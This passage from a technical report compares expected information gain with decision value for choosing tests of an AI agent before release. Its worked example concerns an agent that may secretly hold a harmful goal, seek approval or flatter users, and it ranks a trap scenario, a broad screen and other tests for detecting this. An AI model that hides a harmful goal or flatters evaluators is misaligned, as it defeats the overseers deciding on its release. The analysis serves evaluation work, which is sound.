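In the worked example, R is 100 and W is 10. At the prior of 5%, U is 5 units. The broad screen raises U to 7.5 after a flag and lowers it to 0.31 after a pass, for an average of 0.19 × 7.5 + 0.81 × 0.31 = 1.675. The screen's decision value is the drop in U from the prior to this average, 5 − 1.675 = 3.325 units.

Other decisions lead to familiar measures:

| Task | Loss | Uncertainty | Expected fall |
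|---|---|---|---|
| Report a probability for each goal | Minus the log of the probability given to the true goal | Shannon entropy | Expected information gain |
| Name the goal | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 1 minus the highest probability | Gain in classification accuracy |
| Estimate a number | Squared error | Variance | Expected fall in variance |
| Release or hold | R for a wrong release, W for a wrong hold | min(pR, (1 − p)W) | Decision value of the release test |

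The second row is the simplest to derive. If the evaluator names a goal that has probability pᵢ, she is wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ. She therefore names the most likely goal, and her uncertainty is the chance that this goal is wrong.

This changes the ranking of the tests again. If she has to say whether the agent is harmful, she is right 95% of the time without a test, by always saying it is harmless. The trap scenario raises her accuracy to 97.05%. The broad screen doesn't raise it, because the agent is probably harmless even after a flag. But the screen is the best test for the release decision. Anyone who ranks tests by their gain in accuracy is treating a wrong release and a wrong hold as equally bad.

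Weak evidence always has value under expected information gain but not always under decision value, because the two criteria measure uncertainty with differently shaped functions. Plotted against the probability of a harmful goal, entropy is a smooth curve that peaks at 50%. The uncertainty for the release decision rises in a straight line to a peak at the release threshold, here 9.1%, and then falls in a straight line. Either result of the weak probe leaves the evaluator on the same side of the threshold as before, so her uncertainty becomes 4.4 or 7.3 units and still averages 5. Entropy is curved everywhere, so its average falls whenever a test can change her beliefs.

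DeGroot also argued that measures of uncertainty based on payoffs and those based only on probabilities are less distinct than they seem. Any suitably regular measure whose average never rises with new evidence can be derived from the payoffs in some decision problem. Choosing entropy therefore means implicitly choosing a set of payoffs.

Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, apply DeGroot's idea to machine learning, where a model's trainers choose which data to collect. They call the lowest expected loss a generalised entropy and argue that it is the right measure of how useful the data turned out to be. They also explain that the best action must be found for every possible result before averaging, which is rarely feasible with complicated models and many actions. In a release-or-hold decision, finding the best action only requires comparing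 two numbers, so the main difficulty is estimating the probabilities and the losses.

### When the decision is to report beliefs

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) meant his measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions". In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, his student Bernardo (1979) starts from the problem that scientists usually have no clear idea how much their results are worth. He shows that choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain still maximizes expected payoff if the decision is what to report.

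A blog post with the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, goes through the argument. For an evaluator, the steps are:

1. She reports a probability q for each goal. Her payoff depends on this report and on which goal turns out to be true.
2. The payoff must reward honesty. Whatever she believes, her expected payoff must be highest if she reports exactly those beliefs, and lower for any other report. Statisticians call such a payoff strictly proper.
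3. The payoff must be local, which means that it depends only on which goal is true and on the probability she gave to that goal. How she divided the rest among the false goals makes no difference.
4. If the payoff also changes smoothly with the report, it must have the form A log q(true goal) + B. Here A is a positive constant, and B may depend on the true goal but not on her report.
5. Since she reports her actual beliefs, her expected payoff is −A × H(beliefs) plus the average of B, where H is Shannon entropy.
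6. The decision value of a test is her expected payoff with the result minus her expected payoff without it. The average of B is the same in both, because her posterior probabilities average out to her prior. What remains is A times the expected information gain.

For an evaluator who gets this payoff, the flattery test is the best of the four. With A = 1, B = 0 and logarithms to base 2, it raises her expected score from −1.236 to −0.286, a gain of 0.95.

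The theorem gives a good reason to use expected information gain if testing is meant to produce a set of probabilities, for example in a report for readers whose decisions the evaluator doesn't know. It doesn't show that a company choosing between release and hold should use expected information gain, because the company isn't rewarded for accurate probabilities.

Locality is also hard to defend here. Suppose an agent has the intended goal, and two evaluators both give that goal a probability of 60%. The first puts the remaining 40% on approval seeking, and the second puts it on the harmful goal. Both get the same logarithmic score, but the company would release the agent after the first report and hold it back after the second, losing 10 units.

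The theorem gives even less support to targeted information gain. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that the logarithmic score is the only proper local one when there are more than two possibilities. If the only question is whether the goal is harmful, the probability of one answer fixes that of the other, so every score is local. A squared-error score would also reward honest reporting of probabilities. It would rank the four tests in the same order but with different gaps between them. The trap scenario and the broad screen gain nearly the same number of bits, 0.115 and 0.108, but the trap scenario reduces the expected squared error by 2.2 times as much.

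### How information limits decision value

The two criteria are still connected in one direction. Tuisov showed that very little information can't be worth much if the possible loss is bounded, and a simple formula quantifies this result.

Let D be the spread of the payoff difference between the two actions. In the worked example, holding the agent instead of releasing it gains 100 units if the goal is harmful and loses 10 if it is harmless, so D is 110. Let I be the expected information gain in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Then

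decision value ≤ D × √(I/2)

The proof looks at one result at a time. DeGroot measures what a result is worth by comparing the best action under the new beliefs with the action the evaluator would have taken anyway, and he uses the new beliefs to judge both. By this measure, a result is never worth less than zero, even if it leaves her less certain than before. For the logarithmic score, the measure becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior:

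K = Σ posterior × ln(posterior/prior)

The first example in this report included a flag that raised the evaluator's entropy from 1.36 to 1.52 bits. Its divergence is 0.65 bits. A pass has a divergence of 0.06 bits, and the weighted average is 0.16 bits, which is the test's expected information gain. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. A result helps only if it makes her switch actions. Before the test, she expected a switch to gain nothing or to lose something. Her gain after the result is therefore no more than the change in what she expects from switching.
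2. That change is at most D times the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that the result moves from some goals to others. If a result moves 10% of the probability, the expected payoff difference can change by at most a tenth of its full spread.
3. By a theorem known as Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(K/2).
4. The average of these square roots over all results is at most the square root of the average. Since the average of K is I, the decision value is at most D × √(I/2).

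The same argument works with more than two actions if D is the largest spread for any pair. With only two actions, the evaluator can halve the bound, because shifts toward the action she would not choose without the test and shifts away from it balance out on average, and only shifts toward it can help her.

For the weak probe, I is 0.0013 nats, so its decision value is at most 2.8 units, or 1.4 with the halved bound. If the probe costs more than that to run, she can reject it without working out which results would change her decision. The bound is loose, because the probe's actual decision value is zero.

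The bound is often useless for more informative tests. The flattery test's 0.95 bits give a limit of 63 units, but even perfect information would be worth only 5. She can get a tighter bound by using targeted information gain for I, which the proof allows whenever the payoffs depend only on the targeted question. The flattery test's targeted gain is zero, so its limit is also zero.

Information gain puts no positive lower bound on decision value, even with targeted information. In the worked example, the oversensitive alarm gave ten times as many bits about harm as the rare catch but had no decision value. An evaluator can therefore rule out a test when its information gain is low, but she can't use information gain alone to show that a test is worth running.

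### Free tests and their exceptions

The evaluator can calculate the value of the broad screen by multiplying each payoff by the probability of getting it:

| Result | Release | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | −3.325 | 0 |
| Pass | 7.825 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 0 |

Without the screen, she must choose one column for both rows, and the best total is 4.5. With the screen, she can choose the better entry in each row, which gives 0 + 7.825 = 7.825. Picking the best entry in every row never gives a lower total than picking the best column. The two totals are equal only if one action is at least as good as any other after every result.

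This argument proves a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. A free test never lowers the expected payoff, and raises it if some result would make the evaluator strictly prefer a different action. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note that was unpublished until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

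The theorem assumes that running the test changes nothing else in the table. In a game, other people may respond to knowing that the evaluator will be better informed, and Wheeler discusses games as an exception to Good's principle. Suppose a developer does less safety work because it learns that an outside evaluator will run the broad screen. If this raises the chance of a harmful goal from 5% to 35%, the expected payoff with the screen is 3.8 units, less than the 4.5 units without it, even though the screen itself is free.

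Good also assumed that the decision-maker is certain that she will update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that someone who is unsure of this can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence. If a company holds back an agent after any flag, however weak, running the weak probe lowers its expected payoff by 0.4 units, because it holds back too many harmless agents. An evaluator who expects this reaction has a reason not to run the probe.

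A third exception concerns people who can't give exact probabilities. An evaluator might say only that the chance of a harmful goal is between 1% and 10%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to such imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how to act on them.

### Small amounts of information and choosing one test at a time

Under Good's theorem, a test can be worth nothing, and weak tests often are. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* shows that if information is worth nothing at first but something later, its marginal value must increase over some range. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition for this that depends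 only on how the information arrives, not on the decision-maker's preferences.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the usual intuition. With a limited number of actions, each one is best over a range of beliefs. If the prior is inside such a range, evidence that barely moves it can't change the action.

For example, suppose a fault leaves only 20% of the broad screen's reports genuine and replaces the rest with random flags and passes at the same overall rate. The evaluator can't tell which are which. A flag now raises the probability of a harmful goal from 5% to only 9.0%, just under the threshold of 9.1%, so the screen has no decision value. It would have some value if more than about 20.5% of the reports were genuine. Above that point, its value would rise linearly with the genuine share, reaching 3.325 units when all the reports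 are genuine.

Whitmeyer shows that whether a small amount of information has value depends on what kind of information it is. He measures the amount by how far beliefs move on average, and one such measure is the fall in Shannon entropy. If the decision-maker gets the most useful information of a given amount, even a small amount has positive value, and further amounts bring constant or diminishing returns. If she gets the least useful information of that amount, then for almost every prior a small enough amount is worth nothing.

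His proof relies on choosing between experiments at random, and the same method works for the screen. The faulty screen gives about 0.005 bits. The evaluator could get the same amount on average by running a working screen with a probability of 4.6% and no test otherwise. This would be worth 0.15 units, because she would occasionally get a result strong enough to act on. If she can get only a little information on average, she should therefore prefer a small chance of strong evidence to weak evidence every time.

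DeGroot proved that the expected value of two tests is the value of the first plus the expected value of the second once the first result is known. This holds for every decision, although earlier writers had thought that only Shannon's measure had this property. For the two runs of the weak probe, the first run adds no value and the second adds all 0.07 units, so an evaluator who values tests one at a time never runs the first.

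She may also misjudge a test if she ignores evidence that will arrive later. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* finds that the promise of free information later makes buying information now less worthwhile only if the decision-maker is exactly indifferent between actions at the start. Otherwise, the promise can lead her to acquire more. For example, if the evaluator knows that a colleague will give her the result of one independent run of the weak probe, buying another run herself is worth 0.07 units instead of nothing.

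An evaluator who uses decision value should therefore compare whole sets of tests, including plans in which the next test depends on the last result. Blackwell's theorem shortens the list somewhat, because replacing the weak probe with the broad screen in any set never lowers the set's value, as long as both are independent of the other tests for any given goal and the screen costs no more. But the number of sets grows quickly with the number of tests. Twenty candidate tests form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and for each one she would need to know how often the tests fail together.

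## Arguments for information gain when the decision is not settled

Every decision value so far depends on a table of payoffs, and evaluators of real AI systems seldom have one that everybody accepts. Like the scientists Bernardo had in mind, an evaluator may be unsure what her results are worth. Her colleagues may disagree by a factor of fifty about how bad a wrong release would be. The company may later retrain the agent, restrict access to it or withdraw it, and nobody has yet listed those choices or worked out their payoffs. Other developers and regulators may also use her results for their own decisions.

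Someone who does not yet know which decisions she will face might reasonably want beliefs that are useful for many purposes. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that beliefs get their value from the decisions they lead to, but that a person can value them before she knows what those decisions will be. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, add that reinterpreting the data for every task may be too much work. Expected information gain suits this situation because she can calculate it without specifying any payoffs. The flattery test, for example, had no decision value until the developer had the option of correcting flattery, so she could have missed it if she had considered only decision value.

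The main reply is that she can treat the payoffs as uncertain too, and average over them.

### Averaging over disputed payoffs

Suppose she thinks the loss from a wrong release is equally likely to be 20, 100 or 1,000 units, while the loss from a wrong hold is still 10. If the company will settle on one of these figures before it decides whether to release, she can average each test's decision value over the three cases. With the values from the worked example, the average is 1.14 units for the trap scenario and 2.97 for the broad screen.

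If the dispute will still be unresolved when the company decides, she should average the losses first, because the company will have to choose one action for all three cases. The average loss is 373 units, which puts the release threshold at 2.6%. The trap scenario is then worth 1.94 units and the screen is worth 7.14. The screen is better either way, and the flattery test is still worth nothing.

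Sometimes she can choose a test without assigning probabilities to the payoffs. The screen is more valuable than the trap scenario whenever a wrong release is between 7.6 and about 320 times as bad as a wrong hold. Colleagues with different estimates in that range can still agree on the test.

### Entropy as an average over thresholds

Expected information gain is an average of decision values, at least for a yes-or-no question such as whether the goal is harmful. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the theorem behind this result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and a more general version to Schervish in 1989.

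Let p be the probability of a harmful goal and c the release threshold. Scale the two losses so that they add up to 1. A wrong release then loses 1 − c and a wrong hold loses c. The derivation has four steps:

1. The evaluator holds the agent if p is above c and releases it otherwise, so her lowest expected loss is min(p(1 − c), (1 − p)c).
2. Give each threshold the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) and add up the losses. At thresholds below p she holds, which contributes

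   ∫₀ᵖ (1 − p)c / (c(1 − c)) dc = −(1 − p) ln(1 − p)

3. At thresholds above p she releases, which contributes

   ∫ₚ¹ p(1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = −p ln p

4. The sum is the Shannon entropy of the yes-or-no question in nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

A test's decision value at any threshold is how much we expect the test to reduce the loss from step 1. Adding up these values across thresholds with the same weights therefore gives the targeted information gain.

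With equal weights, the two integrals are (1 − p)p²/2 and p(1 − p)²/2. Their sum is p(1 − p)/2, a quadratic measure of uncertainty. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses equal weights in the same way to derive the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast.

Schervish proved that essentially every score that rewards honest probabilities corresponds to some set of weights on decision thresholds. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof for smooth scores. If someone whose probability for yes is t gets her best expected score by reporting t, a tiny change in her report must leave that expected score unchanged. The sizes of the change's effects on her score when the answer is yes and when it is no must therefore be in the ratio 1 − t to t. The losses from the two possible errors in a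 decision with threshold t are in the same ratio. The score therefore works like a collection of decisions, one at each threshold.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim checked the result for the logarithmic score by simulation in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). In their example, someone must either release an answer that may be faulty or pay for a human to review it. They compared several ways of combining two probability estimates and measured how far each fell short of the best possible forecast. The shortfall in the logarithmic score matched the weighted sum of extra costs over all thresholds to four decimal places.

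Che and colleagues explain that the more sharply the graph of an uncertainty measure curves at some probability, the more weight the measure gives to decisions with that threshold. Entropy curves everywhere, so it gives every threshold some weight, while the measure for a single release decision puts all its weight on the release threshold.

### Whether the average fits a release decision

The entropy weights grow without limit near 0 and 1, and Tammet and colleagues note that they have no finite total, so they can't be probabilities. Levinstein explains that a weight combines how likely a decision with that threshold is and how much is at stake in it. One way to separate the two, based on the losses in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), is to treat every threshold c from 0 to 1 as equally likely, with a loss of 1/c for a wrong release and 1/(1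 − c) for a wrong hold. At a threshold of 9.1%, a wrong release loses 11 and a wrong hold loses 1.1. At 0.1%, the losses are 1,000 and about 1.

The lower half of this range plausibly describes releasing an AI system, since a wrong release can be far worse than a wrong hold. In the upper half, a wrong hold is the worse mistake, and it becomes worse without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. Few people would describe the release of a possibly harmful agent that way.

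The effect on the ranking is easy to see if the information from the two best tests is split at a threshold of 11.6%, where they have equal decision value (figures are rounded):

| Release thresholds | Trap scenario | Broad screen |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11.6% | 0.051 bits | 0.089 bits |
| Above 11.6% | 0.063 bits | 0.019 bits |
| All | 0.115 bits | 0.108 bits |

The trap scenario ranks first only because of the information it gives about decisions in which a wrong release is less than 7.6 times as bad as a wrong hold. An evaluator who is sure that her decision is not one of these has no reason to count that information. Equal weights are even less appropriate for her, because they put 88% of the total weight on these decisions, which have thresholds above 11.6%.

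Very low thresholds can also get too much weight. In Levinstein's example, someone who thinks the chance of a house fire is 1% will pay far more for insurance than someone who thinks it is 0.01%, but one in a million and one in ten million are the same for practical purposes. A developer may likewise have a probability of harm below which it would do nothing differently.

Which test looks best can depend on the weights. In another of Levinstein's examples, a fan thinks her team has a 50% chance of having won. She can find out who pitched, which would move her estimate to 25% or 75%, or try a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the winner and otherwise gives no information. Finding out who pitched is better by the squared-error score but worse by the logarithmic score. It can change only decisions with thresholds between 25% and 75%, while the other source can change a decision with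 any threshold.

Other common measures also contain implicit payoffs. One is the area under the ROC curve, a standard summary of how well a classifier separates two groups. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed that, for a calibrated classifier, this measure implies an undesirable spread of cost ratios.

Full information gain makes an even stronger assumption, because it applies the same weights to the question about flattery and so treats mistakes about flattery as seriously as mistakes about a harmful goal. The ranking of tests also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the goals, a problem Levinstein raises for scores in general. If she splits approval seeking into four equally likely kinds, a test that could only tell those four apart would gain 0.95 bits, as much as the flattery test, although nothing about the agent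 has changed.

### Later decisions and other users

De Lara's theorem supports part of the case for information gain. If a later decision is separate from the release decision, it can add to a test's value but cannot reduce it, so the test's decision value for the release alone is the minimum total value it could have.

Suppose that seven companies will see the evaluator's results, and that each can use the flattery test to decide whether to correct the agent, for a gain of 0.475 units. The test would then be worth 3.325 units in total, as much as the broad screen is worth for one release decision. But if each company must also decide whether to use the agent at all, with the same payoffs, the screen would be worth seven times as much too. Reuse therefore favors the flattery test only if more than seven times as many companies face a choice about flattery as about harm.

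Unlisted actions that compete with release are harder to deal with. Whitmeyer proves that removing options never makes every kind of information more valuable, except in trivial cases where either all the removed options or all the remaining ones were never worth choosing. An evaluator who leaves real options off her list will therefore undervalue some tests at some priors and may overvalue others.

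Information gain has a similar weakness, because it covers only the goals the evaluator has listed. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that people who are unaware of some possibilities can misread evidence so badly that information has negative value, even if they have the right probabilities for everything they have thought of. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2016) finds that the value of information and the value of becoming aware of new possibilities have a constant sum, so one falls as the other rises. If the evaluator suspects that she has missed something important, extending her lists may help more than running another test.

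For a yes-or-no question, readers with different thresholds can each calculate a test's value from its hit rate and false-alarm rate, so they don't need a single score for each test. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) shows that if one source of information is more valuable than another in each of a basic set of threshold decisions, it is more valuable in every decision. Readers who can't agree on a prior could compare worst cases instead. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) develops a ranking of this kind, which can order more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's can. It assumes the decision-maker sees the whole distribution of results, which would take many runs of a test.

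A company that compares tests for different decisions also needs a common unit. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example with two equally risk-averse departments. The first can accept or decline a coin flip to win or lose $1,000. The second chooses between a sure $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. At some levels of risk aversion, learning the gamble's outcome before choosing raises the first department's expected utility more, but the second department would pay more for the information. The gain in expected utility and the price a department would pay are sure to rank information the same way across decisions only if the company is risk-neutral, as every calculation here assumes. Otherwise, the price is usually the better figure to report, because it is easy to combine with other financial considerations.

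Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, tested plans for collecting data that other people will use. In one simulation, an experimenter spread 24 noisy measurements over 16 candidates, such as drug compounds, and a cautious user then picked one or none. Choosing measurements by information gain did worse than choosing them for a user less cautious than the real one. When two users had different rules and options, a plan that weighed both of their decisions did better than plans tailored to either user alone. Its advantage was greatest when the users had few candidates in common.

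### Whose payoffs count

Suppose a developer counts a wrong release as a loss of only 3 units because most of the harm would fall on other people. It would then release the agent unless the probability of a harmful goal exceeded 77%. Even a flag from the trap scenario raises that probability only to 75.9%, so the developer would release the agent whatever any one of the four tests showed, and none of them has any value to it. If a regulator made the decision and counted the same mistake as a loss of 1,000 units, the broad screen would be worth 5.575 units.

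If the developer makes the decision, however, the tests also have no value under the regulator's payoffs, because no result would stop the release. A test's value depends on both who acts on the result and whose losses count. Iqbal and Rainforth separate these by using one party's losses to judge an experiment and another party's rule to choose the action.

A test can be worth much more when the developer and the regulator have different payoffs than it would be to a single decision-maker. If the developer counts a wrong release as a loss of 100 units, it will hold the agent if the screen flags it and release it otherwise. The screen is then worth 46 units by the regulator's payoffs, because without it the developer would release an agent that the regulator wants held.

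Someone else's decision rule can also make a test harmful. Suppose the prior probability of a harmful goal is 10%. Without a test, the same developer would hold the agent back. If the agent passes the trap scenario, the probability falls to 4.3% and the developer releases it. The test is worth 4.9 units to the developer and −31 to the regulator. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that when someone else's rule makes information harmful in this way, no measure of uncertainty, including entropy, can rank all experiments correctly.

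Another of their simulations shows the danger of planning only for one's own decision. A manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good. When the manufacturer inspected only until it had reached its own decision, the consumer accepted fewer than 1% of batches. The average loss was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for random inspections and 0.43 for inspections chosen by information gain. Planning for the consumer's rule reduced the loss to 0.27.

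The result gives some support to information gain when the evaluator doesn't know who will act. But much of the difference came from the manufacturer stopping its inspections too early. When it planned for its own decision but had to use the full inspection budget, the loss was 0.41, about the same as with information gain.

### Committing in advance

A developer can also adopt a binding rule for how it will respond to each test result, or a regulator can impose one. Iqbal and Rainforth give the example of a legal duty to act on a safety inspection in a certain way.

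Their simulated drug trials show how such a rule can create a reason to test. A company that planned as if the regulator shared its beliefs and payoffs would run no trial, and would gain nothing under the statistical test the regulator actually applied. Plans made for that test were worth up to about €58 million. By the same reasoning, a developer set on releasing a system has a reason to run a safety test if the system must pass it before release.

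The rule for acting on results has to suit the test. If the developer with a loss of 100 must hold the agent after any flag, the flattery test is worth −2.25 units, because it would make the developer hold back half of all harmless agents. Writing down the action for each result also helps identify tests with no value, because they lead to the same action whatever the result.

A commitment can also give the developer a reason to avoid testing. If a rule made it hold after a flag, the developer that counts only 3 units for a wrong release would lose 1.28 units by running the broad screen. The rule would therefore have to specify which tests the developer must run. It would also have to allow for evidence or options that appear later, because a fixed response may no longer be best.

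### Mixed rules

Targeted information gain is the simplest compromise. The evaluator has to name the question that matters but doesn't need to quantify the losses. In the worked example, she gives up 0.42 units this way, and she would overlook the flattery test if correcting flattery later became an option.

She could instead average decision value over the thresholds she finds plausible. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores the probabilities that AI agents give for their own success using adjustable weights proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), where c is the threshold. With α = 1 and β = 10, the mean threshold is 9.1%, and the weight falls steadily as the threshold rises. If the two losses always add up to 110 units, as in the worked example, the average value is 2.22 units for the broad screen, 1.93 for the trap scenario and 0.05 for the weak probe.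 The evaluator has to defend her choice of α and β, and the average still leaves out actions she hasn't listed.

A third approach is to choose most tests by decision value but reserve some time for exploration. Suppose she has time for two tests and runs the broad screen first, then the flattery test because it has the highest information gain. She gives up only 0.07 units on the release decision compared with running the trap scenario second. Compared with repeating the screen, she gives up 0.97 units if the two runs' errors are independent for any given goal.

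She could also assign a value to each bit and add it to the decision value. The flattery test would then score higher than the broad screen if she valued a bit at more than about 3.9 units. By comparison, perfect information is worth 5 units for the release decision, and the flattery test's 0.95 bits were worth 0.475 units when the developer could correct flattery. She would need to expect much larger benefits from other decisions to justify valuing a bit so highly.

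## Computer studies of test selection

An evaluator who ranks tests by the wrong rule loses more on some problems than on others. Researchers have measured these losses in simulations, where they know the truth and can repeat the same choice thousands of times. Most of the simulations are about epidemics, drugs and predictions from data. In the studies on language models, researchers choose benchmark questions or prompts.

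### Choosing when to take one measurement

Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, simulated three problems in which someone takes one measurement and then makes a decision. For each possible measurement, they calculated the expected information gain and the expected cost of the best decision afterwards.

In the simplest problem, an experimenter places one sensor on a 7 × 7 grid to locate a source, but she needs to know only the source's vertical position. Information gain about the full position peaks sharply at the center of the grid. The error in the estimated vertical position is lowest along a broad horizontal band, so she has many good places to put the sensor.

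In the epidemic problem, a health authority counts infections on one day and then sets quarantine rates. The rates must meet a safety requirement with at least 90% probability, at the lowest economic cost. Information gain is highest when infections are counted on day 5, but the expected cost is lowest, and nearly flat, when they are counted between about day 7 and day 11.

In the drug problem, a doctor takes one blood sample and then chooses the smallest dose with at least an 80% chance of reaching a target concentration. Sampling at hour 17 gives the highest information gain, while a search for the lowest cost selects hour 22. But Go and colleagues describe the whole period from about hour 15 to hour 23 as nearly optimal for cost, and sampling at hour 22 gives up little information.

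The epidemic result is less favorable to information gain, because day 5 is outside the range of good days. Go and colleagues plot the costs in their main text but don't state the difference as a number. They put more emphasis on the width of the range, because a hospital that can't take a sample at the best hour can take it at another hour in the range without losing much.

In some simulated cases, no quarantine rate or dose met the requirement, and Go and colleagues simplified by giving these cases the average cost of the others. In a decision about releasing an AI system, the same simplification would treat some of the worst outcomes as average, which could hide much of the value of a test that prevents them.

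Calculating decision value was also slow. Evaluating one day in the epidemic problem took about six and a half minutes, so comparing all 15 candidate days would take over an hour and a half, but the search needed only three to five steps.

### Why some information has no effect on the decision

Go and colleagues also prove a theorem about uncertainty that is irrelevant to the decision. In the sensor problem, the argument is:

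1. Let θ be the source's position, with a horizontal and a vertical part. The decision's costs and requirements depend only on Pθ, where P keeps the vertical part and sets the horizontal part to zero.
2. Represent the posterior by a large sample of possible positions θᵢ. Moving the sensor slightly changes the posterior and so shifts each θᵢ.
3. Let ξ be the sensor's location and J* the cost of the best decision. By the chain rule, the shifts in the sample change the cost by

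   dJ*/dξ = Σᵢ (∂J*/∂θᵢ)(∂θᵢ/∂ξ)

4. Shifting θᵢ horizontally doesn't affect the costs or the requirements, so ∂J*/∂θᵢ is zero in that direction. Only the vertical shifts remain in the sum.

A small move of the sensor that sharpens only the horizontal estimate therefore raises the information gain without changing the loss from the decision. The flattery test in the worked example had the same fault, because all 0.95 bits of its information gain were about which harmless goal the agent had.

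The theorem requires the relevant directions to be the same whatever the truth is. These directions vary in the epidemic and drug models, so the evidence for those problems comes only from the simulations. The theorem also describes small changes to a design, so an evaluator couldn't use it to compare two unrelated tests.

### Deriving the selection rule from the loss

Huang and colleagues, whose loss-based measure of uncertainty appeared earlier, also found a way to avoid searching for the best action after every possible result. It works for a broad class of losses, the weighted Bregman divergences, for which a formula gives the best action directly. One example is a squared error that counts more for some true values z than for others:

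loss = w(z)(z − a)²

Here a is the prediction and w(z) is the weight. The best prediction is the weighted average E[w(z)z]/E[w(z)], and the remaining expected loss is E[w(z)] times the weighted variance. An evaluator can then collect the data expected to reduce that loss most. The logarithmic score is in the same class, but the loss for the decision to release or hold is not. The evaluator doesn't need the shortcut for that decision because there are only two actions to compare.

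They also prove that weighting the loss affects the choice of data in the same way as scaling the prior by the weights. This suggests a simple fix for targeted information gain, which in the worked example ranked the trap scenario above the more valuable broad screen. If the evaluator counts errors about harmful agents ten times as much as errors about harmless ones, she multiplies the prior odds of harm by ten, from 1:19 to 10:19, which raises the probability of harm from 5% to 34.5%. With this prior, the screen gains 0.49 bits and the trap scenario gains 0.36, so the screen ranks first.

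The repair accounts only for one error being worse than the other. The weak probe still scores slightly above zero, although it can't change the decision. If she applies the weights to all three goals instead of the yes-or-no question about harm, the flattery test comes first again, with 0.66 bits.

To measure the cost of using the wrong loss, Huang and colleagues had a program learn a wavy curve from noisy points. It started with three points and chose 25 more. They scored the final predictions by ordinary squared error and by a weighted version in which errors mattered far more where the curve was high. The average losses over 25 runs were:

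| How the program chose the points | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Choosing points for the wrong loss can be worse than choosing them at random. Choosing points for the weighted loss and then scoring by ordinary squared error gave 4.6 times the loss of the matched rule and 1.7 times the loss of random choice. Choosing points for squared error and then scoring by the weighted loss gave a loss 49% higher than the matched rule's, but still much lower than with random choice.

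The matched rule also did better on three real data sets, on concrete, yacht hulls and property prices. On the property data, the researchers tried a loss that penalizes large overestimates more than underestimates. Using the wrong rule often made the loss about ten times as large.

These regression experiments compare rules built for different losses, so they don't directly measure how much performance is lost by using information gain. The classification experiments come closer. In these, a program learned to recognize vehicles, types of land in satellite images, or spoken vowels, and errors on two of the classes counted 50 times as much as errors on the rest. The experiments compared a rule that used these weights with one that chose examples by expected information gain about future predictions. Using the weights led the program to collect more examples of the important classes, which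 reduced the weighted loss.

### Choosing data and using it

A decision-maker can consider her losses both when she chooses an experiment and when she interprets the result. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these two uses of losses separately in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*.

Wan and colleagues study planners who predict some costs and then choose the cheapest plan, as when a delivery company chooses a route. Suppose one model predicts that two routes will cost 1 and 2, and another predicts 10 and 20. The predictions are far apart, but the company would take the first route either way. If one model instead predicts 1.0 and 1.1 and the other predicts 1.1 and 1.0, the predictions are close but lead to different routes. Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number never changes the choice, so Wan and colleagues rescale each model's vector of predictions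 to length 1 before measuring disagreement. The disagreement is then 0 in the first case and about 0.10 in the second, compared with 20.1 and 0.14 without rescaling.

The method keeps a list of candidate models and repeats three steps. It picks an experiment at random, favoring those on which the models' rescaled predictions disagree most. It then estimates how much each model's recommended plans would lose compared with the best plans, and drops the models that do clearly worse than the best model so far. Testing ends when the remaining models agree on the direction of every prediction.

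Wan and colleagues prove that this method discards every inferior model within a finite number of experiments, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes that each inferior model loses at least some fixed amount more than the best one. Without that assumption, halving the bound on the loss takes roughly four times as many experiments, as it does for standard methods. Wan and colleagues also construct a case in which a method that uses only prediction error may never find the best model. In this case, two models miss the truth by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their prediction errors are the same, but one leads to a worse plan.

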